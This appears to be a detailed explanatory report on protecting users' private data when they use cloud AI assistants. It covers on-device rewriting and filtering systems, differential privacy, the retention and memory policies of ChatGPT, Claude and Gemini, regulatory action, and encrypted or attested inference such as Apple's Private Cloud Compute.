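The next table compares the trained model with other methods. GPT-4o was the cloud model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the final answers for every method that has a local step. PUFT is an earlier method that uses a local model with no special training to separate needed details from unneeded ones. A leak means at least one unneeded sensitive detail was sent to the cloud.

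| Method | General requests with a leak | General answers as good as GPT-4o's | Medical requests with a leak | Medical answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original message | Unprotected | Reference | Unprotected | 79.5% |
| Local model alone | None | 89.9% | None | 47.3% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 96.0% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
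| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

On general requests, training added almost nothing to what PUFT achieved. It helped on the medical questions, where PUFT removed too much and PAPILLON leaked in more than half of the cases. Presidio did slightly better than the trained rewriter there, probably because most of the inserted details were of kinds it recognises. When Llama 3.1 wrote the final answers, the trained rewriter overtook Presidio, at 66.7%.

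The leak figures also understate the problem, because they count only the marked passages. When GPT-4o-mini checked for leaks of any sort, including clues that might identify someone in combination, it flagged 68.4% of the trained model's requests, 76.4% of PAPILLON's and 86.2% of Presidio's. In about 6.6% of the trained model's requests, rewriting added a sensitive detail that the user had never given, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a sick child.

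Other researchers search for the least disclosure that keeps an answer good, and one system, Veilmind, adjusts what it removes to the user's intent.

### Agents that collect data themselves

Joan typed everything in her message herself. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, also draws on files, accounts and earlier tasks, so it can send details that the user never typed for the current task.

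Suppose Joan asks an agent on her laptop to find a dentist for her toothache. The agent has her home address, policy number and calendar, and it has a record of her multiple sclerosis from an insurance appeal it helped with last month. A local model runs the agent and sends the search to a stronger cloud model. If the local model includes whatever might be useful, the cloud provider could receive all of this information.

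PrivScope, a system by Seeam and colleagues, checks outgoing text on the laptop. It first splits the text into units, such as an address or a symptom, and labels each with its type and source. Values linked to Joan's identity or accounts, such as her phone number and policy number, go into a table that never leaves the device. Searching for dentists doesn't require these values, though filling in the booking form will.

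The local model then marks each remaining unit as needed by the cloud or not, and any uncertain units stay on the laptop. A stricter rule applies to details from stored data, which can be sent only if the current request depends on them. Joan's multiple sclerosis is therefore not sent unless she asks for a dentist who has experience with it. PrivScope also holds back any detail whose source it can't trace, since the local model may have made it up.

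Finally, the software makes the remaining details as vague as the search allows. Joan's address becomes a neighbourhood, and "tooth pain" might become "dental concern". Seeam and colleagues worked out in advance how precise each kind of detail needed to be, by starting with the vaguest version and making it more precise until the search worked. When the cloud model returns a list of dentists, the laptop uses Joan's exact address and calendar to choose between them.

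In 100 invented medical-booking tasks, PrivScope cut leakage of stored profile details from 17.7% to zero. A language model acting as an attacker recovered private values from the filtered text with 23.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% without protection and 29.3% with Presidio. With GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, 82% of tasks succeeded, compared with 87% without protection and 73% with Presidio. Filtering took about three seconds on a MacBook.

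Yet 88% of tasks still revealed at least one sensitive fact, down only from 96%. Seeam and colleagues had ensured that the users' requests contained sensitive facts word for word, and the search needed some of those facts. PrivScope is much better at holding back what the agent adds than what the user types. It also changed the results. With GPT-4o-mini, the protected search found only 54.1% of the providers that the unprotected search had found, although some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

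PrivScope suits a single search. In longer tasks, the cloud model has to plan each step using the results of the last one, and those results bring in new personal data. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) lets the cloud plan while the device runs the tools. If Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent, the cloud model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT. It returns an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device does the calculation with the real numbers.

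A local model proposes which passages to hide, following a checklist that the user can edit. Ordinary code, which is more reliable, makes the replacements using a registry whose entries can be added but not removed. Before accepting a proposal in full, the code checks that reversing the replacements restores the original text. Once a value is in the registry, the code hides it at every later step, even if the local model overlooks it, but a value that the model never proposes is still sent to the cloud.

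Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the device and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. These results are for the strictest privacy setting, which covered product names and search results as well as personal identifiers. Leakage is the share of private items that reached the cloud.

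| Method | Airline: success / leakage | Shop: success / leakage | GAIA: success / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with a pattern-and-name filter | 66.7% / 49.9% | 28.4% / 51.5% | 23.3% / 15.1% |
| PAPILLON, adapted for agents | 54.7% / 94.4% | 39.8% / 95.5% | 35.0% / 86.7% |
| PAAC | 64.0% / 15.7% | 58.5% / 16.2% | 31.7% / 20.0% |

PAAC's advantage is clearest on the shop tasks. On GAIA it leaked slightly more than the simple filter, and with only 20 tasks the differences in success there mean little. Protecting privacy also greatly reduced the share of tasks PAAC completed. Without protection, it completed 84.7% of the airline tasks and 89.8% of the shop tasks. Gemini alone, also unprotected, completed only 59.6% of the shop tasks, so some of PAAC's lead comes from its division of labour, regardless of what it hides.

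PAPILLON's leakage of around 90% is far higher than the 7.5% that Li and colleagues reported. The company's name can be added to a job application at the end, but an agent can't look up an order without its number, so there is a reason for the local model to leave the number in. The privacy setting also counted far more things as private. The 7.5% figure applies to the writing tasks on which Li and colleagues tested PAPILLON, not to agents.

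PAAC depends on having the right tools. If Joan asks for a travel plan and the agent has no map or flight search, the cloud model can't use information from its training about her destination, because it receives only a label.

Sending instructions back to the device also works for some images. *ReCast* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns a chart into text on the device, replaces its names, topic and most of its numbers, and draws a new chart from the result. The cloud model studies the false chart and replies with a short program, which the device fills in with the real numbers and runs. The method also handles recorded speech, by having a synthetic voice read out the altered text. On 4,000 questions about charts and recordings, it answered 75.1% correctly, about 92% of what the cloud model achieved with the originals. Some information about the source leaked in 7.95% of requests. The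 method works for charts because they are mostly names and numbers that software can redraw, which isn't true of a photograph of Joan's rash.

### Differential privacy: noise with a guarantee

All these systems rely on a local model's judgement, and none can guarantee a limit on how much an observer will learn. Differential privacy provides this guarantee by adding random noise to the data in a way that mathematically limits what the result can reveal.

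For text leaving a device, the definition compares any two possible originals, x and x′. Whatever the software sends, call it y, must be nearly as likely to have come from one as from the other:

Pr[x produces y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[x′ produces y]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the output is equally likely whatever the original was, so it reveals nothing and is useless. At ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. An observer who initially thought Joan was equally likely to have sclerosis or arthritis could become at most 73% sure of either after seeing the output. At ε = 5, the maximum factor is 148, and the observer could become more than 99% sure.

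One way to apply this to a prompt is to randomly replace its words with related ones. SanText and CusText, two tools that Pei and colleagues describe, work roughly this way. For Joan's sentence "My insurer won't cover the infusions for my multiple sclerosis", the software might have a list of 20 candidates for each word, including the word itself. The simplest scheme keeps the true word with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 19) and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random.

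At ε = 1, each word has a 12.5% chance of staying unchanged, so only one or two of the ten will probably remain. The cloud might receive "Our insurer can't pay these tablets with her severe arthritis", and would then help with an appeal for the wrong person, treatment and disease. Restoring the original words afterwards wouldn't help, because the argument itself would be about arthritis.

Raising ε to 5 keeps each word 88.7% of the time, but all ten survive only 30% of the time. A single change, such as "won't" to "will", can ruin the request. The guarantee also becomes almost meaningless, because the ε values of separate words add up. The whole sentence has an ε of 50, and e^50 is a 22-digit number. A longer message needs either more noise or a weaker guarantee. Harmless words also get as much noise as private ones, unless something first picks out the private ones.

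*Prϵϵmpt* (read "Preempt"; Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters only particular values in the text. When the answer depends only on a value's format, as with a name or card number, Preempt uses format-preserving encryption, as Elmahallawy and colleagues do for phone and card numbers. Keeping the format seems to matter, since GPT-4 answered all 31 test questions correctly with this encryption, but only 71% when random strings replaced the values.

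When the answer depends on the value itself, as with an age or a salary, Preempt adds noise. It uses metric differential privacy, a looser version of differential privacy in which the limit is e^(ε × distance between two values) instead of e^ε. The chance of sending the number i in place of the true number x is proportional to e^(−ε × |x − i| ÷ 2), so numbers near x are the most likely.

With ε = 1, Joan's age of 52 would go out unchanged about 24% of the time, and within two years of the truth about 72% of the time. Seeing the reported age could shift an observer's odds between 52 and 53 by a factor of at most 2.7, so they couldn't be sure which was right. Between 52 and 62 the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost no protection. The provider is meant to learn roughly how old Joan is, because advice about pensions or screening depends on her age. If a message contains several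 such numbers, they have to share the ε, so each gets more noise.

Preempt did well when the answer didn't depend on exact figures. Translations were almost as good as with the original text, and it hid 97% of the personal values in them, compared with 71% for PAPILLON. In questions about company accounts, the noise made the answers inaccurate. The median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2. By default, Preempt can't remove the noise from an answer afterwards, so it would be unsuitable for Joan's appeal deadline. Yuan and colleagues add that noisy numbers cause problems for agents. If the cloud model receives a plausible false balance and rent, it may subtract them itself instead of sending the calculation to the device, and return a wrong answer that looks finished.

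The guarantee also covers only the values that Preempt's detector finds, not the meaning of the rest of the message. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage." Preempt would send this sentence unchanged because it contains no name to encrypt and no number to blur.

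## Let users manage what the provider keeps

Someone who wants advice on helping that neighbour has to mention the abusive marriage, because the question is about it. Joan has to include her diagnosis in her appeal for the same reason. No filter can hold back a detail that the answer depends on, so the provider will receive some sensitive text. Once the text arrives, user controls let Joan decide how long the provider keeps it and what else the provider may use it for.

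A filter also has to act before the message leaves, when nobody knows which details will be useful later. Joan may not want an assistant to bring up her multiple sclerosis when she asks for a soup recipe, but she may want it to take her condition into account next month when she asks about exercise. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* argues that some people are tired of repeating facts that others consider sensitive. Its example is a gluten allergy, which an assistant needs to know about whenever it plans a week's meals.

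Settings also apply to data that a filter on Joan's laptop can't reach, such as her memory entry and emails from a connected account. Their weakness is that the provider carries them out. Although Joan can read what Osaurus sends, she can't check whether the provider has deleted a chat from its servers.

### Training, human review and advertising

OpenAI trains models on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists several exceptions. Voice mode and the coding tool Codex have separate switches. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user has chosen. If a user clicks the thumbs-up under a single answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

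Anthropic asks each Claude user whether it may train on their chats. If a user agrees, the company may keep their chats in its training systems for up to five years in de-identified form, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If the user later opts out or deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use the affected chats in future training. But those chats stay in any training run already under way, and nobody can remove them from a finished model.

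Gemini has one setting, Keep Activity, for both chat history and training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that turning it off keeps new chats out of both training and the user's history, and disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Workspace apps. When ChatGPT first offered a training opt-out in 2023, users who chose it also lost their chat history, according to a report at the time in The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI has since separated chat history from training. An insurance appeal can take months, so Joan would want to keep the chat. ChatGPT lets her do that and still refuse training, whereas in Gemini she has to accept both or neither.

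Opting out of training doesn't stop people from reading chats. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read them for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle a legal matter, and to improve models. Opting out removes only the last reason. Google still uses human reviewers for safety when Keep Activity is off.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, dated August 2026, allows the company to use past chats to personalise advertisements on its Free and Go plans if the user consents. Users who refuse can choose between generic advertisements, which may still draw on the current chat, and an ad-free version with tighter usage limits. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats for advertising.

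### Deletion and temporary chats

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. Users can delete one conversation or all of them, so if Joan regrets typing her policy number, she has to delete the whole exchange, including the draft letter. Archiving a chat only sets it aside, and locking it hides it from the sidebar and search, but OpenAI keeps the chat in both cases.

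Users need to manage attachments separately from chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file can be in the user's Library as well as in the chat, and deleting the chat doesn't delete the Library copy. Joan's photograph of the refusal letter could therefore remain stored after she deletes the conversation she uploaded it for.

All three assistants offer temporary chats, which Claude calls incognito chats. These don't appear in the user's history, create memories or become training data. The provider still receives them and stores them for 72 hours (Gemini) or about 30 days (ChatGPT and Claude).

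ChatGPT can also use existing memories in a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a choice between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" that users make before their first message and can't change afterwards. If Joan picks "Personalized", the assistant may bring up her illness in a chat she started to keep things separate. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, which OpenAI may use for memory and training if her settings allow it. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data longer than 30 days.

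Gemini is the only one of the three that deletes ordinary chats on a schedule by default. Refusing training on Claude doesn't clear out old chats, so Joan has to delete them herself. Anthropic's current help page applies the 30-day retention period to chats that the user has deleted. Claude's rules are easy to misread because, when Anthropic introduced the training choice in 2025, it described a "30-day data retention period" for people who refused, and The Decoder reported that their conversations would be "stored for just 30 days".

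Users can also export their data to see much of what a company holds or to switch to a competitor, but moving the data creates another copy. If Joan imports her Claude memories into Gemini, Google saves them with her other Gemini activity and may train on them, while Anthropic keeps the originals until she deletes them.

Closing an account is the most drastic option. ChatGPT users can permanently close theirs from the settings menu. Gemini is part of a wider Google account, and Google keeps some records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until that person deletes the whole account. For many people, this would also mean losing their email.

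### Defaults and retention periods

The table shows the terms for personal accounts in the second half of 2026. The ChatGPT column is based on OpenAI's help pages from October and November, the Claude column on Anthropic's help pages from July and August, and the Gemini column on Google's notice from July. The figure for Claude's temporary chats comes from Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
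|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | User has to choose | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months; user can choose 3, 36 or no limit |
| Provider's copy after deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Depends on Google's general retention rules |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
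| Copy for training or quality review | No fixed limit once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Chat flagged for breaking the rules | No fixed limit | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Chat attached to feedback | May go into training | 5 years | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Health details in memory | Possible | Only if the user allows it | Possible |

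No provider has the shortest retention period or the most cautious default in every row. Gemini's temporary chats expire soonest, but users can't delete the copy of an ordinary chat that a reviewer has seen. Claude's memory has the strictest rule on health, but Anthropic's limits for training and flagged chats run to years. Those limits are definite, whereas OpenAI says it may keep data longer for security or legal reasons and gives no maximum.

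De-identification explains several of the long retention periods. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, so it can't find the chat if the user later asks for deletion. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from an account. This protects Joan if the text itself doesn't identify her, but her message begins with her name, which would remain after the account number was removed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* mentions automated tools that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", which could remove or obscure her name. Like filters on a laptop, these tools can miss details, and Joan can't check the result before the company stores it.

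### Why deleting a chat can leave a memory behind

A memory is text that the system writes from a chat and stores separately. Deleting the chat removes the memory only if the software has recorded which chats the memory came from and acts on that record.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory, which kept one summary of the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. When a user deleted a chat, its contents dropped out of the summary within a day. Anthropic announced a replacement on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, but these remain when the user deletes the chat.

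Under the new design, Joan can open a topic and correct one line without changing the rest, but she loses the automatic clean-up. Restoring it might be difficult, because a single topic can combine details from many chats, and some details may have come up in several of them.

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are separate items that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that it selected as useful. The other kind draws on the whole chat history and changes as that history does. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove information to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it. A saved memory remains after its chat is deleted, and ChatGPT can create new memories from a chat that remains.

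To make ChatGPT forget her illness, Joan would have to:

1. delete the saved memory that mentions it, and correct the memory summary if it appears there;
2. delete the appeal chat and any later chat that mentions the illness, including archived ones;
3. delete the refusal letter from her Library;
4. disconnect her email if the insurer's messages are in it.

OpenAI may then keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button, which Joan could easily mistake for deletion. It makes the assistant less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if Joan turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.

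The list of what ChatGPT remembers can be incomplete. OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details, and the "Sources" shown beneath an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Anthropic, by contrast, says its settings page lists every topic Claude has saved. A complete list matters because Joan can't delete an entry she doesn't know about.

Gemini's Memory feature refers back to the chats themselves. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using something from it. This takes one step, compared with four in ChatGPT, but Joan would have to lose the letter to stop Gemini using the diagnosis, or else turn Memory off altogether. Instructions she has explicitly saved stay until she deletes them. If the information came from a connected app, such as Gmail, deleting it there may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

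Providers can choose to link the two kinds of record. When a user deletes their browsing history in OpenAI's Atlas browser, OpenAI also deletes the memories drawn from that browsing.

### Preventing a memory in the first place

Anthropic also tries to keep some information out of Claude's memory. By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, race, religion or politics. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such topics. If the user allows them, Claude shows another notice each time it saves a memory about one, and turning the setting off again removes the memories already saved. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

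Claude should therefore never store an entry about Joan's multiple sclerosis in its memory unless she asks it to. This default fits contextual integrity better than a delete button, because with a delete button the medical detail could reach an unrelated conversation before she notices and removes it. But the default requires software to recognise sensitive topics, which is also difficult for filters on the device. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar aim, yet Dash and colleagues found health details in its memory.

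Users can pause Claude's memory or reset it. Pausing keeps the existing topics but stops Claude from using them, and anything said during the pause isn't added to memory later. Resetting permanently deletes everything in memory. OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned ChatGPT's memory off.

### Why providers keep data

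The service requires some storage. Joan's chat history has to be stored somewhere for her to open it on her phone, and Gemini needs the recent part of a chat, even a temporary one, to interpret her next message. Google also says it keeps the 72-hour copy in case a system fails.

Abuse detection requires more, because a person planning a scam may spread the work over several days, and an investigator who finds one suspicious message will want to see the others. This is a good reason to keep all chats briefly and flagged chats for longer. It explains less well why Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years but safety scores for up to seven, although a score reveals much less than a transcript.

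Companies also have legal duties to keep payment records for their accounts and to obey valid court orders, including the 2025 preservation order that OpenAI opposed but followed. OpenAI keeps a record of each deletion request so that it can prove it complied with the request.

Anthropic's five-year period is for improving its models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* argues that training on real conversations makes models more accurate and safer. Anthropic makes the same case and adds that chats help it build abuse filters that flag fewer harmless conversations. That would benefit people like Joan, whose questions about drugs and needles a crude filter might flag. But the benefit goes mainly to future users, and Joan can get her letter without contributing her chats, because both companies' assistants still work for people who opt out.

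### Who should have to act

Critics of this arrangement cite Article 25(2) of the GDPR, which requires a company to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule expressly covers how long the company stores data as well as how much it collects. These critics argue that a provider that keeps everything and offers a delete button leaves Joan to do work that is the provider's responsibility.

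She would also struggle to do it, because she would have to understand five or six settings per assistant, notice when the company changes them, and remember the Library. Her neurologist, who is named in the letter, has no account and therefore no settings to change. The approach also assumes that people open these menus, which user studies can test.

The providers' answer depends on the word "purpose". Article 25 limits data to what each purpose requires, and training a model is a different purpose from answering a question. In Europe, OpenAI and Google both justify training on chats by their "legitimate interests". This ground in the GDPR lets a company use personal data without asking first, provided the user's interests don't outweigh its own, and gives the user a right to object. An opt-out fits that ground, whereas relying on consent would mean asking first. Both companies rely on consent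 elsewhere, Google for Memory and OpenAI for personalised advertising, so asking is clearly practical, but they have decided that the law doesn't require it for training.

Wording matters here too. Anthropic presented its 2025 change as "giving users the choice", while The Decoder told readers they "must now actively opt out". Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if a user agrees, and for 30 days after deletion if they refuse. Someone who clicks through a pop-up to get back to work may not realise they have made that decision.

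The critics' best practical evidence comes from the terms providers offer businesses. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education or healthcare workspaces by default. When companies connect to Claude through its programming interface, Anthropic automatically deletes their data within 30 days, except where it needs the data to meet legal duties or enforce its rules, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Some customers can negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the text after answering. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* offered this for its coding tool, though the tool could still store sessions on the customer's own computer for up to 30 days.

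The contrast is clearest for health data. Claude's memory is on by default for Joan but unavailable to organisations with a HIPAA agreement. In OpenAI's healthcare workspaces, the newer version of memory is off by default, and the company tells healthcare staff not to enter patients' health information when they use this version. A nurse at Carrow Valley Hospital would therefore get stricter protection for a patient's diagnosis than Joan gets when she types her own into a personal ChatGPT account.

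Providers could reply that a business customer signs a contract and answers for what its staff do, while a consumer may be almost anonymous. That justifies keeping consumer chats long enough to catch abuse, but it doesn't explain why training should be on for consumers and off for businesses. Business accounts, unlike personal ones, can also give an employer access to staff chats. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, account owners can export incognito chats, and OpenAI gives eligible Enterprise customers access to temporary chats for 30 days. If Joan wrote her appeal on the hospital's account, her employer might be able to read it.

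With a long default retention period, the data may also pass to another company, a risk that no current policy can remove. In late 2026 the chat logs of 20 million users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, entered a bankruptcy sale, according to *AI Weekly*, published by the US privacy group EPIC. OpenAI's European policy likewise allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy. Users can delete their chats before a sale if they hear about it in time, but a provider that had already deleted the chats could not sell them.

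### What regulators have asked for

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been the most active on this question in 2026. In January the ICO (2026) announced that its work had led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including a halt to some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. That month it also published a report on AI agents. The law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), lists data minimisation among the legal issues developers need to address.

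In October the ICO named ten developers that had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, Poireault (2026) describes the commitments as clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessment of safeguards. The ICO requires developers that train on personal data to have a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, ensure individuals can exercise their rights in practice, and show evidence that safeguards materially reduce risk.

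Most of this strengthens user control. Clearer notices and better request forms help Joan if she looks for them, but they don't shorten a retention period or turn off training. The demand for evidence about safeguards is closer to what the critics want, because the company has to provide that evidence without any action from the user.

*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO thinks developers still struggle to comply with UK data protection law when they train models in the usual way, and that it has raised the problem with the government. The ICO has also made the growing personalisation of chatbots a priority, which could bring memory under closer scrutiny.

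According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's position is that a developer using a customer's data to improve its own product is a controller for that use, meaning the party legally responsible for it, even if the customer benefits from the improvement. A provider therefore can't defend that use by arguing that it only handles chats on behalf of a business customer, who bears the legal duty.

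Good defaults and user control can work together. Google reduces the location it stores with a chat to an area of more than three square kilometres containing at least 1,000 users, and Joan doesn't have to change a setting. Claude's rule on sensitive topics is also cautious by default, but she can change it. Providers could likewise leave training off until a user turns it on. They would collect fewer conversations, and the people who volunteered might not be typical users, so the models and abuse filters could improve more slowly.

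## Encrypt conversations so that the provider cannot read them

Every control in a settings menu depends on the provider to carry it out. Supporters of encryption want users to rely less on the provider, by leaving it without a readable copy of their chats. A company can rewrite its privacy policy, and a new owner can drop it. If only the user holds the key to their old chats, neither change lets the company read them, and a court order can't make it hand over readable text.

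Well-meaning companies can also expose private data by mistake. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers behind the company's AI features, notes that a machine that decrypts incoming traffic might log thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault, and that an administrator rescuing data during an outage might accidentally copy private messages. Outsiders usually can't detect these mistakes, and a promise not to log anything doesn't prevent them.

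### Three things called encryption

Companies use "encrypted" for three arrangements. Encryption in transit protects Joan's message between her browser and the provider's servers. Encryption at rest with the provider's key scrambles the stored chat, but the provider can unscramble it at any time. Encryption at rest with the user's key, also called client-side encryption, means the provider stores ciphertext (scrambled text) that only Joan's devices can unscramble.

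The table adds these protections one at a time and shows who could read her message.

| Who might read it | In transit only | Also at rest, provider's key | Also at rest, user's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the same Wi-Fi | No | No | No |
| A thief with a disk from the data centre | Yes | No | No |
| An intruder using a staff login | Yes | Yes | Only while the model is answering |
| The provider itself | Yes | Yes | Only while the model is answering |

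The exception in the last column exists because a model needs unencrypted text. It turns each token into numbers that reflect the token's meaning and calculates with them. Good encryption makes "multiple sclerosis" look like random characters, so the model has no meaning to work with. If Joan returns to an old chat, her laptop has to decrypt the earlier messages and send them to the model again.

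Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts each prompt on its way to the model and stores the chat history with "zero-access" encryption, which Proton can't undo. But Proton's servers decrypt each prompt in order to answer it, according to company documentation quoted in *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a post on Proton's user forum. At that moment Joan would be relying on Proton's policy, as she does with any other provider. IT Security Guru's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0, doubling down on zero-access encryption* (2026) describes the assistant as built so that not even Proton can read what users type, which is true of the saved history but not of prompts being processed.

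She would still be better off than with an ordinary assistant, because a thief who copied Lumo's database would get only ciphertext. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 help pages don't list user-held keys among the privacy options for personal accounts. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT. It already lets large business customers manage their own encryption keys. This means they can cut off access later, but OpenAI's servers still use the keys to run the service. Anthropic published research in 2025 on running models in sealed environments, which are meant to protect conversations while the model is answering.

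### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor or server. Its hardware encrypts the memory and blocks the machine's other software, including the operator's management tools, from reading it. Sealing alone wouldn't help Joan if the program inside saved her message, so her device also needs evidence of which program is running. With her appeal, the process would go like this:

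1. **Measure the software.** As the server starts, a chip computes a hash of the program it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single line.
2. **Publish the fingerprint.** The operator adds it to a public log whose entries nobody can quietly remove, and releases the program for inspection.
3. **Attest.** The server creates two linked keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them and stays in the sealed area. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This signed statement is an attestation.
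4. **Check.** Joan's phone verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
5. **Answer and delete.** The phone locks the message with the public key, so only the approved program can open it. The program runs the model, encrypts the answer for the phone and deletes both.

Apple says it also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which administrators normally depend on. It says each restart creates a new random key for the storage drive, which makes anything left on the drive unreadable. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, takes similar steps. The phone compares the server's fingerprint with a ledger that another company keeps, and encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta can't access (Meta, 2025). Large models run across several machines, so Google's Private AI Compute has the machines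 attest to one another before they exchange data, according to its technical brief.

None of this stops an operator from publishing a bad program. If Apple added a line that saved every message, then logged the new program's fingerprint, Joan's phone would accept the program. The safeguard is that somebody might notice, but Apple promises only to release each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a bad version could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. They would also have to work from compiled code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026) note that Apple publishes only part of the source and that researchers can't rebuild the programs to confirm that they match.

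The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects what the program does. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust data that the system hasn't measured. Suppose the program reads a settings file after the fingerprint is taken, and one setting controls where it sends error reports. An operator could change that setting to collect messages without changing the fingerprint.

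### Relays that hide who is asking

A sealed server can still identify a message's sender from the attached internet address or account. Apple therefore sends requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay can read Joan's address but can't decrypt her message, while Apple's server can decrypt the message but receives the relay's address instead of hers. The two companies could still link Joan to her message by comparing records.

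Apple still has to limit the service to people entitled to use it, without learning who they are. It uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token, a kind of digital ticket, without being able to read it.

This example uses small numbers, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. All results wrap round at 55, so 56 becomes 1. Apple signs a number by raising it to the 27th power, an exponent only Apple knows, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Joan's phone picks 9 as its ticket number. It also picks a random number, 2, and disguises the ticket number by multiplying it by 2 cubed, which is 8. The result is 72, which wraps to 17. Apple signs 17 and returns 8. The phone divides by 2 and gets 4, which is a valid signature for 9 because 4 cubed is 64, which wraps to 9. When the phone later presents 9 and 4, Apple can confirm that it signed the ticket but can't tell which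 phone asked for it.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the real tokens on Macs and iPhones. Each device has a long-lasting token that proves it is eligible and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. They found that the one-time tokens worked two to five times, and that Apple's servers accepted tokens copied from another Mac. More importantly for privacy, each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the long-lasting one. A server with all three could work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

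These flaws didn't expose anyone's messages. Linking requests would matter if Joan gave her name in one and asked about her illness in another. A relay also doesn't remove names from messages, so a filter on Joan's device would still be useful if she began one with "I'm Joan Petrie".

### What the systems cover in late 2026

| System | What it covers | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | Apple's own servers, and Nvidia and Intel hardware at Google |
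| Google Private AI Compute | Selected features, initially on Pixel phones | Google's AI chips and AMD processors |
| Meta Private Processing | Optional AI features in WhatsApp, including Incognito Chat | AMD processors and Nvidia chips |
| Proton Lumo | A general assistant | Proton's servers, which decrypt the prompt |
| Confer | A general assistant | A trusted execution environment |

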